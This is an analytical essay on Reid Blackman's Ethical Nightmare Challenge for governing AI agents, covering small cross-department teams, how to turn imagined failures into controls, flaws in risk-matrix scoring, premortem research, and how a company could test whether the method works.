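Blackman also argues in the article that humans can no longer review each output before anything happens once agents become advanced. According to IDM, his reason is that these agents handle more data than a person could take in in real time. This undermines his 2023 advice, which included human intervention as one remedy for hallucination and fabricated reasons. He concludes that companies must rely much more heavily on testing before launch and monitoring afterwards.

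Arithmetic supports Blackman's argument that people can't review everything an agent does. If an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and each review takes 30 seconds, reviewing them all would take almost 42 hours. But if 1% of those actions move large sums or can't be undone, a company could still require approval for them, which would take 25 minutes. This would work only if the company can identify those actions in advance and the reviewer considers each of the 50 rather than approving them automatically.

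### Who is to blame?

Blackman thinks there is no general answer to who is at fault when an AI agent fails. Asked about accountability, he compares such a failure to a helicopter crash, where investigators have to ask whether the fault lay in the design, manufacturing or maintenance, or with the pilot or air traffic control. An agent, he says, is really a set of tools "cobbled together more or less intelligently", although people think of it as a single thing. The fault might lie in a tool from another company, in the language model, or in changes the company's own developers made to that model.

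The comparison also suggests that a company would need a record of what its agent did. Crash investigators can examine wreckage and maintenance records, but without such a record, the company may never learn which part failed.

Blackman holds whoever approved the agent partly responsible, since people can approve a system negligently or recklessly. But he says that person is approving something "fundamentally unpredictable", and that it wouldn't be right to blame them for failures they couldn't reasonably have foreseen.

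That seems fair, but it excuses less than it might appear to. Blackman also says that agents can obviously go badly wrong. An executive who gives an agent access to the company's bank account may not foresee its exact mistake, but can foresee that a mistake would be expensive, and could set a spending limit. The company may also owe its customers compensation even if no individual was at fault.

Once a team has used Blackman's method to write down a nightmare and how it could come about, the person who approves the project can no longer say that nobody could have seen it coming.

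## How does an organization turn nightmares into controls, and does the method work?

In 2023, Blackman still wanted companies to work from the top down. According to Chuck Gallagher, Blackman's essay that year advised them to educate senior leaders and get their agreement, analyse gaps and feasibility, then write and carry out a strategic plan. A bank worried about its chatbot misleading customers, for example, would first teach its executives how chatbots fail and settle which failures it couldn't accept. It would then compare its existing tests and staff with what it needed, and work out which gaps it could feasibly fill. The people building the chatbot would get no instructions until the executives had agreed.

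### Why Blackman gave up on the top-down order

A large company usually takes at least a year to pass an AI policy, and sometimes two. The fastest Blackman has seen is nine months, he told People Managing People. His team can draft a policy in a couple of days, according to Pedowitz Group, a consultancy whose podcast he appeared on. But then working groups, outside stakeholders, senior executives and lawyers all give their input, and the policy has to be put on the board's agenda.

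An AI policy may soon be out of date. Gallagher (2026), in *AI Ethics Programs Are Failing*, retells a story from Blackman's May 2026 HBR article about a Fortune 500 company that spent nearly a year on its policy. The board approved the policy in May 2024, and less than six months later OpenAI released a new kind of AI that made it obsolete.

Blackman's clients also ran into office politics. At one bank, the head of AI innovation was building a programme with his firm when the model risk management department found out and objected that this was its territory. At another company, a department head refused to apply a policy after the company had passed it. One of Blackman's colleagues concluded that clients didn't really care about ethics. Blackman disagreed, because most of the people he dealt with wanted to do the right thing. He first blamed a lack of training, since the technology executives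 leading these programmes had never learned how to change an organization. He later decided that he had been asking too much of them, and that a programme shouldn't need so many senior people to agree before starting.

This is a better argument for small teams than for nightmares. Most of the delay comes from getting a whole company to approve one document, and a company-wide list of nightmares would need approval from the same lawyers. A six-person project team could probably agree on a few specific promises about its own product in an afternoon. Comparing a ten-week nightmare pilot with a year-long values policy therefore can't show whether the time saved comes from the smaller group or from starting with nightmares instead of values.

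### Three questions and a small team

The Ethical Nightmare Challenge (ENC) asks:

1. What are our ethical nightmares?
2. What resources will we use to avoid them?
3. How will we train people to use those resources?

According to Blackman's training site, The Ethical Nightmare Challenge, his 2026 book was the first to set out the approach, but IDM shows that his June 2025 article already used the name and the three parts.

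An ENC team answers the questions for one project, one department or the whole organization. According to Gallagher, the recommended size is five to eight people from different departments, with at least one technologist. For hiring software, Blackman would include people from HR, data science and legal or compliance, and ideally someone from the vendor. The vendor knows how the product works but also wants to sell it, so somebody else on the team needs to be able to check the vendor representative's answers.

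A department-level team supports the project teams beneath it. It might keep an inventory of known nightmares and ways to avoid them, arrange specialized training, or bring project leaders together every month or quarter. Blackman calls this "cascading enablement as opposed to cascading rule-giving".

Companies can keep their existing policies and risk boards. Teams can use the policies as one of their resources, and the board steps in only when a team meets a problem it can't handle. Blackman thinks a central board could not keep up if it had to review every agent, and that no single executive can understand these systems well enough to be accountable for all of them.

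But small teams have a scaling problem too. Blackman suggests creating them only where the risk justifies it, yet according to Pedowitz Group he considers almost every use of agents high risk. Suppose a company has 200 agents and gives each one a six-person team that meets three hours a week for ten weeks. That comes to 36,000 hours, or about 20 people working full time for a year. One team could cover several similar agents, and a good library would save time, but somebody would still have to decide which agents were similar enough to share a team.

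Because the board has a smaller role, a team also has to recognize when a problem is beyond its expertise. People who have spent months on a project usually want it to launch, and a board has less stake in whether it does.

### From a nightmare to a control

Blackman doesn't expect a group of experts to get far with only the three questions, so he gives them a worksheet and a seven-step method. His training site advertises the seven steps without listing them, and his interviews describe only parts of the method. This list is therefore partial and doesn't follow his numbering:

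- Name the specific nightmares.
- Work out the pathways, or the ways in which each nightmare could come about.
- Score each nightmare by likelihood and impact, and start with the highest scores.
- Choose controls, score the nightmares again, and decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to deploy the system.
- Train the people who will build or use it.
- Set up monitoring for after the launch.

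Blackman illustrates how specific a nightmare should be with an agent that emails internal documents and can read a database of customers' financial information. The nightmare is that the agent sends a client's financial details to Brian Johnson instead of Barry Johnson. "Data gets leaked" would be too abstract.

The pathways matter because they call for different controls. If the agent picked the wrong Johnson from the address book, it could ask the user to confirm the name before sending. That wouldn't help if the address book listed Brian's address under Barry's name. If the agent's job is only to email internal documents, the team could remove its access to the financial database, which would deal with both pathways.

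Blackman lets the client company decide how much risk is acceptable. That's reasonable for a consultant, but the people who would bear much of the harm have no say in the decision. The customers whose finances might end up with Brian Johnson would probably set a lower limit than the company would. A team could invite a customer representative, or at least ask itself what it would be willing to tell customers about the risk it had accepted.

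### A marketing agent that invents features

Another of Blackman's examples is a marketing agent that writes advertisements and makes up product features. The following numbers are illustrative.

The agent writes 1,000 advertisements, and 50 of them contain a false claim. The data scientist on the ENC team connects the agent to the product database so it can look up features, and the number falls to 20. Blackman says that a technical fix can reduce hallucinations but not eliminate them, and that the business owner is the one who knows where to put a human check. So the team adds a reviewer. If she catches 80% of the false advertisements, four get through, and if she catches 40%, 12 do.

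Raising the reviewer's catch rate from 40% to 80% therefore stops eight more false advertisements, leaving four. If technical work instead halved the agent's errors from 20 to 10, the weaker reviewer would miss six. In this example, training the reviewer prevents more false advertisements than further engineering, and a team that stopped after Blackman's second question would miss that.

The team can't assume that the reviewer will catch 80% of false advertisements, however. Only one advertisement in 50 is now false, and automation bias makes it easy to approve advertisements without checking them properly. The company could measure her catch rate by slipping 50 known false advertisements into her queue. If she found 20 of them, the rate would be 40%, half of what the team had planned.

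Even four may be too many. An advertisement that gets the number of pockets on a jacket wrong is embarrassing, but one that invents a crash-test result for a child's car seat could get someone killed. The team might let the agent write about jackets but not car seats.

### Does imagining failure help?

Researchers have studied several of an ENC team's practices, including imagining failure in advance. In a "premortem", the people planning a project suppose that it has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the technique in *Performing a Project Premortem*, a 2007 HBR article. According to Klein, research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

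Mitchell, Russo and Pennington's finding in *Back to the Future* (1989) was narrower. They asked people to explain events that were either past or future, and either certain or merely possible. When an event was certain, people gave longer explanations, and a larger share of their reasons referred to specific incidents. Whether the event was past or future made little difference after accounting for certainty. The researchers did not test whether the explanations later proved correct.

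*Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) tested the premortem itself. In the experiment, 178 people evaluated a plan for handling a flu epidemic, some by doing a premortem and others by methods such as criticizing the plan or listing its pros and cons. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan the most. That could help a team that's too eager to launch, but lower confidence is only an improvement if people had overrated the plan.

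Neither experiment involved a team that had to build controls and deal with the results, but they do suggest an easy change of wording. A team could suppose that the agent sent the file to the wrong Johnson last Tuesday and ask what happened, instead of asking how the agent might make that mistake.

### What engineers do

Blackman compares his method to aircraft engineering, and the resemblance is close. Fault tree analysis, which engineers at Bell Labs developed in the early 1960s for a missile system, starts with a disaster and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it, much as Blackman's method goes from a nightmare to its pathways. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from the parts of a system. Engineers ask how each part could fail and what would follow, and typically rate each failure by its severity, its frequency and how hard it is to detect.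 They multiply the three ratings, deal with the highest products first, and then rate the failures again.

This long record shows that listing failures is practical, but not that any particular team will list the right ones. In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009), Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two groups of hospital staff from the same British health trust separately analyse how the trust used two antibiotics. Only 17% of the failures they identified appeared on both lists, and the groups often scored the shared failures quite differently. With just two groups, the study can't show how much teams usually differ. But ENC teams also draw people from several departments and score what they list, so a company shouldn't treat one team's worksheet as definitive.

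Engineers also tend to have better data on failures than ENC teams do. An aircraft manufacturer may have years of records on how often a valve sticks. A team assessing a new agent usually has to guess how often it will fail, and an update to the underlying model can make last month's records misleading.

### The trouble with scores

Blackman's teams rate how likely a nightmare is and how bad it would be, then combine the two into a nightmare score. Many companies do something similar with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. In a mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox found that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. When the likelier hazards tend to be less severe, he wrote, the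 grids can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

Suppose a team scores a risk from one to three for likelihood and from one to three for impact, then multiplies the two scores. It counts a probability under 10% as unlikely and one over 50% as likely. For impact, losses between $100,000 and $1 million get two points, and larger losses get three.

| Nightmare | Chance | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
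|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends out faulty invoices | 60% | $110,000 | 3 × 2 = 6 | $66,000 |
| Agent leaks the customer database | 9% | $50 million | 1 × 3 = 3 | $4.5 million |

The invoices score twice as high as the leak, although the expected loss from the leak is about 68 times larger. A team that worked down its list in order would wrongly start with the invoices.

Blackman hasn't said in his interviews how the two ratings combine, so his worksheet may avoid this error. But nightmares are very bad by definition, so a team may give almost all of them the top rating for impact. The ranking would then depend on likelihood, which the team knows least about.

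Comparing a nightmare's scores before and after adding controls is safer than ranking different nightmares, but it can still mislead. In the example above, a control that cut the chance of a leak from 45% to 11% wouldn't change the score, while one that cut it from 51% to 49% would. Teams could avoid much of this problem by writing down rough ranges, such as "between 1 and 5 in 100 this year", and using the score only to start a discussion.

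### How would anyone know that it works?

Blackman criticizes the values-first approach for never defining success. He defines it as the nightmares not happening. Everyone can understand that measure, and a company would certainly notice some failures. But disasters are rare, so a short period without one is little evidence that the method works.

Blackman offers clients pilots with two or three teams. If three teams each launch one independent project and none leads to a nightmare, the true rate of nightmares could still be as high as 63% per project. That is the 95% upper bound, because at that rate all three projects would avoid a nightmare about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). With 30 nightmare-free projects, the bound falls to about 10%. A company would need about 300 to show that the rate was below 1%.

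Even a long clean record wouldn't prove that the teams were the reason for it. If 5% of projects would go badly wrong without the teams, there is still an 86% chance that three projects would all avoid serious failure without them.

Gallagher writes that Blackman's clients are piloting the teams in six to ten weeks and reducing risk during the pilot, but he gives no figures. If the evidence is a drop in nightmare scores, the teams are evaluating their own work. There appears to be no independent evaluation of the ENC and no published data from a pilot. Blackman and his clients are best placed to supply data, but Blackman sells the method and his clients have little reason to publicize their near misses.

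A company could get better evidence without waiting for a disaster. If it had 40 agents due for review, it could assign ENC teams to 20 of them at random and leave the others to its usual process. Testers who didn't know which agents were in which group could then try to make all 40 fail. If the ENC group had clearly fewer serious faults, that would be much stronger evidence than a year without a scandal. The company could also count near misses, such as false advertisements that the reviewer stopped, although the count might rise at first because people had started looking.

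### Failures that nobody imagined

Blackman once told Thinking on Paper that companies should define their nightmares "in a comprehensive way" and then put in controls. No team can be sure its list of nightmares is comprehensive, because the list contains only what somebody thought of. Blackman now accepts that agents can fail in ways nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

A company can roughly estimate how many nightmares it has missed by having two teams list them separately. Suppose one team lists 12 and the other lists 10, with six in common. The second team has found half of the first team's nightmares. If it has also found half of all nightmares, there are about 20 in total, and the two teams have found 16 of them. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The true number is probably higher, because colleagues tend to think of the same dangers and miss the same ones.

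Kirsten Martin and Bidhan Parmar assume that some mistakes will get through. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Designing Ethical Technology Requires Systems for Anticipation and Resilience*, they argue that companies need one set of systems to prevent foreseeable errors and another to recover from the rest. Their advice on anticipation would suit an ENC team. They suggest logging mistakes AI has made elsewhere, having colleagues attack the design, and making a system pass tests at each stage before it gets more investment, as a drug has to pass clinical trials.

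Their advice on resilience goes further than Blackman's three questions. They want companies to treat every system as a permanent trial version, let people appeal against its decisions, and set money aside to repair the damage it causes. They would also protect employees who report problems and pay outsiders who find them. One of their examples is Amazon's system for judging and firing delivery drivers, which gave contract drivers no explanation and no appeals process they considered workable. According to a Bloomberg report they quote, Amazon's managers found it cheaper to trust the algorithms than to pay people to investigate mistaken firings. The managers could already imagine the mistakes, but other people would bear most of the harm.

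To catch unforeseen failures, Blackman says each project team has to create tools for monitoring its system after launch, because a company can't "set it and forget it". In his 2025 article, he also called for training employees to recognize when a system is malfunctioning, and for clear protocols for intervening. A new failure can then go into the department's inventory and the next round of training. If the marketing agent starts inventing customer reviews as well as product features, the team adds that nightmare, and reviewers learn to look for it.

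This is a good way to avoid repeating an accident. It works less well for a failure that does most of its damage before anyone notices, or one the monitoring wasn't built to detect. A tool that checks advertisements against the product database won't detect that the agent has begun showing the most expensive loans to the poorest customers if the ads describe those loans accurately. Customer complaints might reveal the problem, but someone has to read them and have the authority to switch the agent off.

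The three questions also don't cover people a failure has already hurt. An ENC team could count an appeals process or a compensation fund as a resource. But Blackman's second question is how to avoid nightmares, and a team that takes it literally could finish the worksheet without deciding who will tell the client that their bank details went to Brian Johnson.
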